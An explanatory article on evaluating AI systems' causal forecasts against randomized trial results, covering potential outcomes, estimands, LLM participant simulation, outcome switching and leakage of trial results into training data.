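# Scoring AI Causal Predictions Against Randomized Trial Results

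## What a randomized trial reveals and what it leaves hidden

A causal prediction states what would change if someone took a particular action, such as how many more patients would recover on a drug or how far a tutoring programme would raise test scores. People now ask AI systems for such predictions, but the answers are hard to check because nobody can observe how a patient who took the drug would have fared without it. Randomized controlled trials partly solve this problem. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group or a comparison group, and the difference between the groups' outcomes estimates the treatment's average effect. Anyone who recorded an AI system's forecast of that difference beforehand can then grade it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) does this with large language models, which are AI systems trained on text.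 The models forecast effects from plans that researchers file before their results are known. The forecasts are graded against results released after the models' training cut-off dates, so the training data should not contain those results. How informative such a grade is depends first on what the trial measures.

### Two potential outcomes, one observed

Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each person. Y(1) is the outcome the person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome they would have without it. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the individual treatment effect.

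The idea goes back to a 1923 paper on crop trials that Jerzy Neyman wrote in Polish, published in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. He pictured a field divided into plots, and one urn for each crop variety. Each urn holds one ball per plot, marked with the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. Drawing a ball from one urn removes the balls for the same plot from all the others, because once a plot is sown with one variety, nobody can observe what another would have yielded there. Donald Rubin later extended the framework to studies without random assignment, but Rubin (1974), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, still concluded that researchers should randomize whenever possible.

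Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the name "fundamental problem of causal inference" to the fact that nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, and so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. For example, a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme has no test score from the same year on the standard one. Holland points out that even working out what a light switch does by flicking it on and off requires assuming that the room behaves the same way from one moment to the next and that the first flick had no lasting effect. Laboratory scientists routinely make assumptions of this sort, but they are much harder to believe for a year of schooling or a surgical operation.

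The notation also requires two conditions. First, an effect must be defined relative to a stated alternative, such as a placebo, another drug or no treatment. The full specification of what a trial sets out to estimate, including this comparison, the population, the outcome and the time point, is called its estimand. Second, one person's outcome must not depend on who else receives the treatment. Vaccines against infectious disease are the classic exception (Athey and Imbens, 2016, *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*). Without this second condition, each person in a group of N people has up to 2^N potential outcomes, one for every way of assigning the treatment.

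### Why random assignment works

Holland's "statistical solution" replaces the effect on an individual with the average treatment effect, which is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a stated population. Since the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, the average of Y(1) can come from one set of people and the average of Y(0) from another.

Take four patients, with symptom-free days in a month as the outcome, and suppose for the moment that both potential outcomes are known.

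| Patient | Y(1), with drug | Y(0), without drug | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Carla | 14 | 6 | +8 |
| Dev | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Average | 10 | 8 | +2 |

A trial gives the drug to two of the four, chosen at random. If Ana and Ben are chosen, the researchers see 12 and 9 days in the treated group and 6 and 9 days in the other, a difference in means of 10.5 − 7.5 = 3. The other five possible pairs give differences of 4, 1, 3, 0 and 1. None of the six results equals the true average effect of 2, but all six are equally likely and their mean is 12/6 = 2. Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased.

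If a doctor instead gives the drug to Ana and Carla, the patients most likely to gain from it, the difference between the groups is 13 − 9 = 4, twice the true effect. It will be 4 every time the doctor chooses that way. When the drug is assigned by drawing lots, who receives it doesn't depend on how they would respond to it.

The argument holds for any table of potential outcomes. Athey and Imbens write the difference in means as the true average effect plus an error:

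estimate = true average effect + (1/N) Σ Dᵢ × [ (N/Nₜ) Yᵢ(1) + (N/N_c) Yᵢ(0) ]

Here N is the number of participants, Nₜ the number who get the treatment and N_c the number who do not. Dᵢ equals N_c/N if person i gets the treatment and −Nₜ/N otherwise. The potential outcomes are fixed, so chance affects only Dᵢ. The average of Dᵢ over all possible draws is zero, so the average error is also zero.

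Any single trial still carries an error. The standard error measures its typical size, and across the six draws above it is √2, or about 1.4 days. Researchers who run only one draw have to work it out from a formula. The exact variance of the estimate, which is the square of the standard error, has three terms:

variance = Sₜ²/Nₜ + S_c²/N_c − Sₜ_c²/N

The first two depend on how much Y(1) and Y(0) vary from person to person, and the two groups in the trial supply estimates of both. The last depends on how much the individual effects vary, and no trial supplies that directly, because no one has observed a single individual effect. Researchers usually leave it out and report

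standard error = √( sₜ²/Nₜ + s_c²/N_c )

with sₜ² and s_c² the variances they find in the two groups. This errs on the side of caution. For the four patients the first two terms come to 8.67 and the third takes away 6.67, so leaving it out more than quadruples the variance. Splawa-Neyman had already noticed the problem in 1923 and suspected that it had often led researchers to dismiss a real difference between crop varieties as chance. The overstatement vanishes if the treatment has the same effect on everyone. It also vanishes if researchers treat the participants as a random sample from a very large population and want the average effect there.

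Random assignment also supports a simple test of whether a treatment had any effect. Athey and Imbens apply it to a labour market programme with 185 people in the treatment group and 260 in the comparison group, where the treated group later earned about $1,790 more on average. If the programme had changed nobody's earnings, each person would have earned the same in either group, so repeatedly reshuffling the group labels shows how large a gap chance alone produces. Only 0.44% of reshuffles produced a gap that large. The programme evidently raised some people's earnings, but we can't tell from the data whose.

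### The same result from two different drugs

Suppose now that 1,000 patients enter a drug trial, 500 in each group. With the drug 300 recover, or 60%. Without it 250 recover, or 50%. The risk difference is the share of people with the outcome in the treated group minus the share in the comparison group, here 10 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance within a group is close to p(1 − p), where p is the share with the outcome, so the standard error is

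√( 0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500 ) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval as well, which runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, in this case from about 3.9 to 16.1 points. If they repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true average effect. The interval is about the average only. It does not mean that 95% of patients gain somewhere between 4 and 16 points, which would make no sense for someone who either recovers or does not.

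Effects on outcomes measured on a scale need another unit, the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, which measures how widely people's results spread. Dividing the effect by the SD gives the standardized effect. A tutoring programme that adds 5 points on a test with an SD of 25 has an effect of 0.2 SD, as does one that adds 2 points on a test with an SD of 10.

To return to the drug, every patient belongs to one of four types, according to what would happen with it and without it. Here are two drugs that would both produce 60% against 50%:

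| | Recover either way | Recover only with the drug | Recover only without it | Recover neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Drug B | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |

Drug A helps 10% of patients and harms nobody, while Drug B helps 50% and harms 40%. Another 50% of patients would recover with or without Drug A, and another 10% with or without Drug B. In the treated group, the patients who recover are those who would recover either way and those the drug helps, which is 60% for both drugs. In the comparison group, they are those who would recover either way and those the drug would have harmed, which is 50% for both. If the participants are a random sample from a large population, every possible set of trial data is exactly as likely under Drug A as under Drug B, so enrolling more patients would not help tell the drugs apart.

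Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that, in general, even unlimited trial data cannot determine the share of people a treatment harms. The exceptions are degenerate cases where, among people with the same recorded characteristics, everyone in the treatment group or everyone in the control group has the same outcome. The data do set limits. A patient harmed by the drug would recover without it, as 50% of patients do, and fail to recover with it, as 40% do, so the share harmed cannot exceed 40%. It could be as low as zero, because the drug does better on average. Any share in between also fits the data, and the share helped is always 10 percentage points higher than the share harmed.

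A lung cancer trial cited in *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide the limits can be. Adding the drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy improved survival. Severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients on the combination and 65.8% of the placebo group, a gap of 1.4 points. Under Kallus's formula, ignoring sampling error and patients' characteristics, these percentages are consistent with a treatment that causes a severe event in anywhere from 1.4% to 34.2% of all patients. At the upper limit, it would also prevent one in nearly as many others.

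This distinction matters when deciding whom to treat. With Drug A, no way of choosing patients could raise the recovery rate above 60%. With Drug B, a test that identified the patients who benefit would raise it to 100%, while giving the drug to everyone would prevent four in ten patients from recovering when they would have recovered without it. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) makes the more general point that one average is compatible with many distributions of individual effects, each of which calls for a different policy.

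Researchers can get a single figure for harm by adding assumptions. Wu and Wang (2026) go through several in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*. If the drug never harms anyone, it helps 10% of patients. If a patient's outcome with the drug is statistically independent of the outcome without it, the drug helps 30% and harms 20%. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) requires a characteristic, recorded before treatment, that is associated with Y(0) but makes no difference to the effect once Y(0) is taken into account. Some of these assumptions may be reasonable for a particular drug. But the 60% and the 50% are the same throughout, so the difference between 0 and 20% harmed comes from the assumption. A forecast of harm graded this way is therefore graded partly against the assumption.

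### Four kinds of causal answer

Suppose some dental clinics have run a randomized trial of text-message reminders. A researcher could ask an AI system to predict how the reminders affect the trial's participants on average, a subgroup, one named person, or people somewhere else.

| Answer about | Everyday question | What the trial offers as a check |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's population | How much did reminders raise attendance among the patients in the trial? | An unbiased estimate with a standard error |
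| A subgroup | How much did they raise it among patients over 65? | The same, but less precise, since fewer people are in the comparison |
| A named individual | Would Maria have come on Tuesday if the clinic had texted her? | No observation of the effect |
| Somewhere else | How much would the same texts raise attendance at a clinic abroad? | Indirect evidence, which depends on how similar the patients and clinics are |

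A subgroup result can look like a step towards the individual, since "women over 65 with diabetes" is closer to Maria than "patients" is. It remains an average, called a conditional average treatment effect. Wu and Wang imagine two subgroups in which 40% survive without treatment and 60% with it. In one the treatment saves 20% and kills nobody, and in the other it saves 50% and kills 30%. An AI system that forecast a gain of 20 points for both would be right twice and would have told no patient which group of responders they belong to. (Testing subgroup forecasts raises difficulties of its own, mostly to do with small numbers.)

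A randomized trial may be impossible for a single case. Athey and Imbens give the example of a firm that has merged, since no randomized experiment will show what would have happened to that firm without the merger. Even when a trial exists, Holland warns that the average effect "may be irrelevant" to a particular unit if effects vary widely across individuals.

A trial's results may not hold in other places. Participants have usually agreed to take part, and Athey and Imbens stress that nothing guarantees they resemble those who refused, let alone people in another country. But results do sometimes carry over. Athey and Imbens cite an analysis of seven randomized experiments on microfinance (small loans to poor households) that found remarkably consistent effects.

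This matters for the oversight of AI because oversight consists largely of checking answers. A person can redo a sum, run a program to see whether it works, or look up a date. The question about Maria may have an equally definite answer, although Wu and Wang note that treating each person's potential outcomes as fixed quantities is itself an assumption. But no record of such an answer exists, so an evaluator marking the AI system's reply has little to go on except whether the reasoning sounds plausible, and the reasoning behind a wrong answer can sound plausible too. For average effects, a trial is one of the few outside checks on causal claims that supply a number independent of the evaluator's judgement and the AI system's skill at explaining.

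A trial checks a forecast only against the quantity it estimates. Suppose two AI systems both forecast a risk difference of 10 points for the drug in the example, but one describes it as Drug A and the other as Drug B. Both earn full marks, although their accounts of what the drug does to patients are very different. If a third system said the drug harms 60% of patients, a large enough trial could refute it by showing that no more than about 40% can have been harmed.

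## Writing a question that a trial can answer

An AI system's answer that "this tablet helps with knee pain" is hard to grade because almost any trial result fits some reading of it. Suppose researchers test the tablet against a placebo in adults over 50 with osteoarthritis of the knee, who rate their pain after 12 weeks. If the tablet group reports no less pain than the placebo group, a defender of the system can argue that the answer was about stiffness or milder cases. An evaluator can be just as unfair by marking the answer wrong because another trial found the tablet no better than ibuprofen, when the system was comparing it with no treatment.

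Drug trials have a standard way of closing such gaps. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on technical rules, finalized a guideline on estimands in 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

### The parts of an estimand

Under the guideline, an estimand specifies the treatment, comparison, population and outcome. It also specifies how to handle events such as stopping the drug, and the summary measure that combines many patients' outcomes into one comparison.

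The question has to state the dose as well as the comparison, because a forecast for two tablets a day may be badly wrong for one. The population matters because trials are selective. If a trial enrols only patients whom other painkillers have failed, a forecast for knee patients in general is about different people. An outcome without a time point gives the forecaster several chances to be right, since pain may fall by week 4 and return by week 12. The summary measure can change how large an effect looks in the same data. If stomach bleeds rise from 1% of patients to 2%, the tablet doubles the risk but adds only one percentage point, so a forecast of "a slight increase" could be judged right or wrong depending on the measure.

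The hardest part to specify is usually how to handle what the guideline calls intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect either what the outcome means or whether it exists. For example, patients may stop the drug, add another one, or die. The guideline describes five strategies for handling such events, and each defines a different question.

| Strategy | What it would mean for extra painkillers in the knee trial |
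|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Count each patient's pain at week 12, whatever else the patient has taken |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what the pain would have been if no other painkillers had been available |
| Composite | Count taking another painkiller as a failure of the treatment |
| While on treatment | Use pain ratings only up to the day the patient takes another painkiller |
| Principal stratum | Estimate the effect among patients who would manage without other painkillers |

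The choice of strategy can double the result. Suppose each group has 200 patients, and success means pain at least 30% lower at week 12. In the tablet group 120 patients succeed, 20 of them after taking other painkillers. In the placebo group 100 succeed, 40 of them after taking other painkillers. The treatment policy strategy gives 60% − 50%, a risk difference of 10 percentage points. The composite strategy gives 50% − 30%, or 20 points. A forecast of 20 points would therefore be exactly right under the composite strategy but double the result under the treatment policy strategy.

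The principal stratum strategy is difficult to apply because it depends on potential outcomes that nobody can observe. Nobody knows which placebo patients would have managed without extra painkillers if they had taken the tablet. The FDA warns against simply comparing the patients who had an event in each group, because the two sets will often contain different kinds of people.

For grading, the treatment policy strategy is usually the safest choice, since it uses outcomes that researchers can record. It cannot handle death, after which there is no pain to rate. If patients leave the study altogether, the guideline treats their later outcomes as missing data, which the trial's statisticians must decide how to handle, so the question should specify that predictions will be graded against the trial's main analysis. Even specialists find some of this unclear, and in December 2025 an industry-sponsored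 working group was still listing topics in the guideline that needed clarification (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*).

With the missing details filled in, the question about the tablet becomes "Among all patients randomized, what will be the difference in mean pain at week 12 on the 0–100 scale, tablet minus placebo, whether or not patients keep taking the tablet or use other painkillers?" The wording is clumsy, but it is specific enough that two people with different opinions of the tablet would have to give an answer the same grade.

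### Significance, direction or size

An evaluator could also ask about the same trial in simpler forms:

- Will pain at week 12 differ significantly between the groups, at the 5% level?
- Will average pain be lower in the tablet group?
- By how many points will average pain differ?

The significance question has a clear yes-or-no answer, but it depends on the number of patients as well as the drug. Suppose the tablet truly lowers pain by 5 points, or 0.2 SD. With n patients in each arm, the standard error of the standardized effect is √(2/n). A result is significant if the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the chance of a significant result is very nearly the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 − 0.2/√(2/n).

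| Patients per arm | Standard error | Chance of a significant result | Chance that the tablet group has less pain | Where 95% of estimates fall (reduction in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 SD | 29% | 92% | −1.9 to 11.9 |
| 400 | 0.071 SD | 81% | 99.8% | 1.5 to 8.5 |

A forecaster who knew the true effect exactly should answer "no" for the smaller trial and "yes" for the larger one, although the tablet is the same. Drugs with different effects can also have the same chance of a significant result. That chance is 81% both for a drug with an effect of 0.1 SD tested on 1,600 people per arm and for a drug with an effect of 0.4 SD tested on 100 per arm. Koyun (2026) adds, in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, that trial success also reflects the sponsor's strategy and choice of endpoint. A company deciding whether to pay for a trial may reasonably want one forecast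 that covers all of these factors, and *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines every question in its forecasting contest by statistical significance. When the aim is to test causal knowledge, though, such questions also give forecasters credit for reading the enrolment figure.

It can also give credit for predictions that take no skill. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) examined 156 comparisons from US survey experiments in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, had simulated the participants. A rule that always predicts zero effect, and so never predicts significance, agreed with the human results on significance in 93 comparisons (60%). GPT-4 agreed in 91 or 110, depending on the method used to calculate the error in its simulated effects.

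The direction question depends much less on sample size, as the table shows. But it ignores the size of the effect, so a prediction that a tablet will lower pain earns the same mark whether pain falls by 1 point or 20. The direction is also easy to guess, because researchers mostly test things they expect to work. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, the economist Eva Vivalt coded outcomes so that positive meant good, and relatively few of the reported effects were negative.

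Asking for the size of the effect avoids most of these problems and also answers the other two questions. Anyone can use the size forecast, its uncertainty and the planned number of patients to calculate the implied chances of a significant result and of a reduction in pain, but can't work out the size from a "yes" to either question.

### Being offered a treatment and taking it

Researchers randomize what people are offered, but people choose whether to accept it. Suppose the researchers run a second trial that offers half of the patients a weekly exercise class. Only 60% of that group attend, and nobody in the comparison group can. At the end, average pain is 46 in the group offered the class and 51 in the comparison group. The effect of assignment, which trial reports often call the intention-to-treat effect, is −5 points.

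The patients who attended have an average pain of 40, and those who stayed away have an average of 55. People who turn up every week may have had less pain to begin with, so it is misleading to compare the attenders with either the whole comparison group, which gives −11 points, or the people who stayed away, which gives −15.

There is a better way to estimate what the class did for the people who went. If the offer alone makes no difference to those who stay away, their counterparts in the comparison group should also average 55. Random assignment means that these counterparts make up about 40% of that group. The remaining 60%, who would have attended if they'd had the chance, must then average (51 − 0.4 × 55)/0.6 = 48.3. Attending therefore changed pain by 40 − 48.3 = −8.3 points. This is the complier average effect, the average effect among people who take the treatment if assigned to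 it and otherwise do not. A shorter calculation gives the same figure:

complier average effect = effect of assignment on the outcome / effect of assignment on uptake = −5/0.6 ≈ −8.3

If 10% of the comparison group had found a similar class elsewhere, the divisor would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The calculation would then also assume that nobody attends a class only when the researchers do not offer them a place.

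One trial has thus produced estimates of −5, −8.3, −11 and −15. A system that forecasts −8 for "the effect of the class" is close to the complier average effect but overstates the effect of assignment by more than half. The question must specify which effect to forecast, and the effect of assignment is normally the better choice because it needs no assumption about why people stayed away. Vivalt worded one question this way, asking for the intention-to-treat effect of eight pooled treatment arms on the probability, in percentage points, that a randomized visitor to a shop makes a purchase. Forecasting the effect of assignment also requires forecasting uptake, so a separate question about attendance helps to locate the error. For example, a forecaster who expected 90% of patients to attend may have judged the effect of exercise correctly but overestimated attendance.

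### Asking for the effect or simulating the participants

One of the two main ways to get a numerical forecast from a language model is to describe the trial and ask for the effect and its uncertainty. Vivalt supplied the study protocol and requested a mean and a set of quantiles (values that the result should fall below with stated probabilities). Vivalt also told the models to allow for chance error in the trial as well as doubt about the true effect. Evaluators need to make this explicit because a range for the true effect is narrower than a range for the estimate that 200 patients will produce.

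The alternative is to simulate the trial. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, prompted a model to respond as members of representative samples of Americans who had seen the experimental materials. They averaged the simulated answers in each condition and took the difference between the averages. This approach uses the actual wording of a message and can produce an answer for any outcome or subgroup. However, the simulated groups may not be comparable, even though the calculation looks the same as in a real trial.

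In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice their normal level and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a shopper. When a product's current price was higher, the model also filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for competing products. These prices do move together in ordinary shopping data, but an experiment is supposed to hold the other prices constant. Human respondents bought less as the price rose, while simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell.

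The simulated people can change along with the setting. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health-coaching programs. If the program discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start to portray him as a serious athlete. Suppose an exercise class lowers everyone's pain by 5 points, and that without it active patients would average 40 and inactive ones 60. In the simulated comparison group, half the patients are active, so the average is 50. Mentioning the class leads the model to portray 70% of the other group as active, so that group would average 46 without the class and averages 41 with it. Subtracting the comparison group's average from this group's gives −9 instead of the true effect of −5, and simulating more patients would not correct the error.

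Lin and colleagues test for such drift by asking the simulated participants about something the treatment cannot alter, such as their race, and comparing the answers between conditions. They found drift in several major model families. Adding relevant details to each participant's description reduced the bias, but less relevant details sometimes reduced it and sometimes made it worse. Gui and Toubia had more success telling the model about the experimental design, which improved results for every model they tested. Doing so also makes the simulation more like a direct question about the effect.

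A model that simulates realistic answers can still estimate a treatment effect inaccurately. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three LLMs simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The LLMs predicted individual responses almost as well as two standard regression methods, but their estimates of average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. Showing the LLMs answers from similar respondents produced the most accurate individual responses but made the estimated effect less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

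Errors in effect size are the most common problem. In the five experiments in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), simulated participants overstated effects by a median factor of between 4.9 and 8.2, depending on how much information the model had about each person. Rescaling can easily correct some of this error. When Shao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's predicted effects by a factor estimated from the other studies, the predictions' squared error was 66% lower than that of always predicting zero, compared with 10% lower before rescaling. A single factor will not always work, because a model may exaggerate some effects and understate others, as GPT-5 Nano did with published effects in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026).

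Direct forecasts have also got effect sizes wrong. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) asked a model what their own simulations would show, and it predicted the signs well but not the magnitudes. GPT-4's direct forecasts for a large behavioural study had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, about the same as the forecasts of 119 experts (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024, *Can large language models help predict results*). But forecasts can correlate highly with results even if every forecast is five times too large. More recent models seem to predict size much better. For three of them, Vivalt fitted lines relating direct forecasts to results and found slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would mean agreement in scale. The studies used different models and trials, so the improvement can't be attributed to the method alone.

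Direct forecasts also help with grading because they can include a range that reflects uncertainty about the real effect. The standard error of a simulated effect doesn't measure this uncertainty, since it shrinks towards zero as the evaluator adds simulated participants, however wrong the model is about real ones.

### Matching the forecast to the published result

Even when a question is carefully written, the paper may emphasize a different outcome, because researchers sometimes change their outcomes after registering a trial, a practice known as outcome switching. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford, led by Ben Goldacre, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. It found discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction in 58 of them, and an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial that the researchers had added without saying so. If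 the tablet had no effect on pain but the paper presents stiffness as its main result, grading the pain forecast against the stiffness result could penalize a forecaster who was right about pain. The evaluator should look for the registered outcome elsewhere, including in the results section of the trial registry, and leave the question ungraded if it isn't there.

Forecasts and results can also differ in sign, scale, standard deviation (SD) or timing. A forecast of −5 points on a pain scale is right if the paper reports "5 points more improvement", but subtracting one number from the other gives an error of 10. A forecast on a 0–100 scale looks ten times too large next to a result on a 0–10 scale. Five points equal 0.2 SD if the evaluator divides by an SD of 25, but 0.25 SD if the evaluator uses an SD of 20 from another table in the paper. A result at week 24 may be little use for scoring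 a forecast for week 12. Automated matching can also compare the wrong groups. Koyun audited 100 pairs of trial arms and found only 76 valid, then repaired the procedure.

Strict matching discards most questions. Vivalt began with 14,103 and kept 1,459. Many of the matching decisions are judgement calls, and anyone who can see the forecasts while making them can improve the score without meaning to. Suppose a question asked about pain at week 12, but the paper reports it at weeks 10 and 14. If a forecast has a 50% chance of landing close to each result, independently, a matcher who picks the result closer to the forecast raises its chance of success to 75%. Checking for mistakes can introduce the same bias, because people look for a unit error when a forecast misses by a factor of ten, but not when a wrong conversion happens to produce a close match.

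Vivalt guarded against this by restricting the information available at each step. AI models wrote the questions from the registered plans without seeing the papers. The reviewers who judged how well each result matched its question could see both, but not the forecasts. A further check of the forecasts' units ran without access to the results. Such blinding keeps the forecast from influencing a matcher's choice of week, though the matcher can still choose the wrong one.

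## Keeping the result away from the forecaster

Leakage occurs when a result reaches the model, by any route, before the model makes its forecast. Preventing it is harder than hiding forecasts from the people who match results to questions, because trial results often become public in pieces. Suppose the knee-tablet trial ends in March. The manufacturer might announce in an April press release that the tablet "met its primary endpoint". An investigator might present a poster at a conference in June, and the full paper might appear in November. A model that makes its forecast in October could already have received the result from both the press release and the poster.

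The surest protection is prospective scoring, in which the evaluator records forecasts before any result is public and grades them afterwards. Since trial results can take years to appear, many evaluators run backtests instead, asking about trials whose results are already public and trying to keep those results from the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how such tests go wrong. Its examples come mostly from news and politics, but most of the problems also arise with trials.

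### Results in the training data

A language model's training data may include the trial's result. The usual defence is to ask only about trials that reported results after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, according to the developer.

Developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and the definitions vary. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025 and a training data cutoff of August 2025. An evaluator who used the earlier date would count three months of results as new even though they may have been in the training data. Some cutoffs may cover only the main stage of training and leave out user feedback collected later.

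Paleka and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Presidents Biden and Xi met in 2023, it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. A developer's standing instructions to a chatbot can also contain news from after its cutoff.

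The model's release date is a safer boundary than its training cutoff, as long as the developer doesn't update the model or its instructions afterwards, but it excludes every trial whose results came out between the two dates. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the cutoff as a compromise, though developers now release models so soon after the cutoff that the two rules may exclude mostly the same trials.

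### Press releases, posters and company filings

Either boundary works only if the evaluator knows when a result first became public, which may be long before the journal article. Interim analyses, conference abstracts and reports to investors can all reveal it. The evaluator can search for the earliest mention, as Vivalt did in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* as part of a three-stage screening process. The search fails if search engines do not index that mention.

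CT Open, the forecasting contest run by Wang and colleagues, automates this search for drug trials. It holds four challenges a year, each with a three-month window. Entrants submit predictions before the window opens and may use any method, including unrestricted web search. When the window closes, the organizers grade only the trials whose first public results appeared during it. The first live challenge, Summer Open 2026, had a deadline of 31 May. Its leaderboard was due in early September, and the Fall Open leaderboard was due in early December.

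The contest has three types of question:

- Superiority questions ask whether the treatment group does significantly better than the comparison group.
- Comparative effect questions ask whether it does significantly better, significantly worse or neither.
- Endpoint questions ask whether the trial, or at least one group in it, achieves a significant positive result on a stated outcome.

To decide which trials count, the organizers' software works through a pool of more than 10,000:

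1. GPT-5.2 searches for any published result from each trial. About 2,000 trials have one.
2. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 search for results from before the window. If either model finds one, the software removes the trial.
3. The same models search for results from after that date, and the software removes the trial if they find none.
4. A separate program searches the web with the trial's title, its registry number and a query written by GPT-5. It also searches four databases of medical papers and preprints. The program works out when each document appeared, and GPT-5 checks whether the document concerns the same trial and reports a result. A single early result removes the trial.

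Press releases often omit the registry number, so in the last step GPT-5 also compares the drug, sponsor, design and number of participants. Any sign of success, failure or safety counts as a trial result.

Wang and colleagues checked the surviving trials against Embase, a subscription database that includes conference abstracts, and found no earlier results. They also searched manually for earlier results from a sample of 50 trials, which took two to four hours and covered more than 200 web pages per trial. They confirmed that 49 had none. The other trial was ambiguous because its lead investigator had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn in 2024, and the poster seemed to show partial results. They dropped that trial and put the procedure's accuracy at 98% or more. However, 98% is the sample estimate, and the true figure could be lower. With one doubtful case in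 50, a 95% confidence interval for the share of contaminated trials extends to about 11%.

Their published scores come from two retrospective sets. Winter 2025 has 605 questions about 314 trials with no public results before 31 January 2025. Summer 2025 has 857 questions about 240 trials with no public results before 31 August 2025. The language models are all from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for each possible answer. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on superiority and endpoint questions and 33% on comparative effect questions.

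| Forecaster | Winter: superiority | Winter: endpoint | Winter: comparative | Summer: superiority | Summer: endpoint | Summer: comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63.8 | 71.5 | 79.1 | 61.6 | 66.5 | 45.7 |
| Small neural network | 57.9 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 85.9 |
| Logistic regression | 58.6 | 70.6 | 67.6 | 73.1 | 67.2 | 49.3 |
| o3-mini | 68.3 | 70.2 | 51.5 | 71.9 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
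| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 54.7 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9 | 80.2 | 54.8 | 73.7 | 57.9 | 49.6 |

The first three rows show standard statistical methods trained on several thousand earlier trials. They scored close to the language models and sometimes beat them. On superiority questions, which make up more than three quarters of both sets, the best language model led the best simple method by about 7 points in Winter but less than 1 in Summer. On the Summer endpoint questions, all three simple methods beat every language model by at least 7 points. The comparative effect scores vary widely because each set has only about 50 such questions.

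Wang and colleagues deliberately included Claude Opus 4.5 in the Winter comparison because its knowledge cutoff is August 2025, so its training data could have included the Winter results but should not have included the Summer ones. On endpoint and comparative effect questions, it was the most accurate of the three language models in Winter and the least accurate in Summer. Wang and colleagues use this to illustrate why tests need fresh trials. But on superiority questions, Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 by 2.3 points in Winter and matched it in Summer, even though leakage should have helped it in Winter. The Winter scores may well be contaminated, but this comparison is weak evidence that they are.

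### What the trial's own record gives away

A forecaster needs the trial's plan, but outcome switching can make the plan hint at the result. If researchers make stiffness the main outcome after seeing the data, a model given the revised plan can guess that the tablet relieved it. Supplying a version from before the results guards against this, and registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov keep earlier versions of their entries. This safeguard can fail because researchers often see results months before the public does, and the date on a revision does not show what they knew when they made it. Vivalt audited the plans supplied to the models and found no main results in them. Excluding papers whose plans mentioned pilot findings or early statistics such as take-up made little difference. Vivalt still could not rule out revisions influenced by results.

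Routine updates to a registry entry can also reveal a trial's result. When a trial ends, the researchers replace the planned number of participants with the actual number, and if they stopped early, they state why. A reason such as "stopped for futility" all but reveals the result. Koyun therefore based the headline results on prompts restricted to the protocol, and separately reported results from prompts containing the posted record. Removing whole fields does not help, though, if someone has added a hint to a description that is still needed for the forecast.

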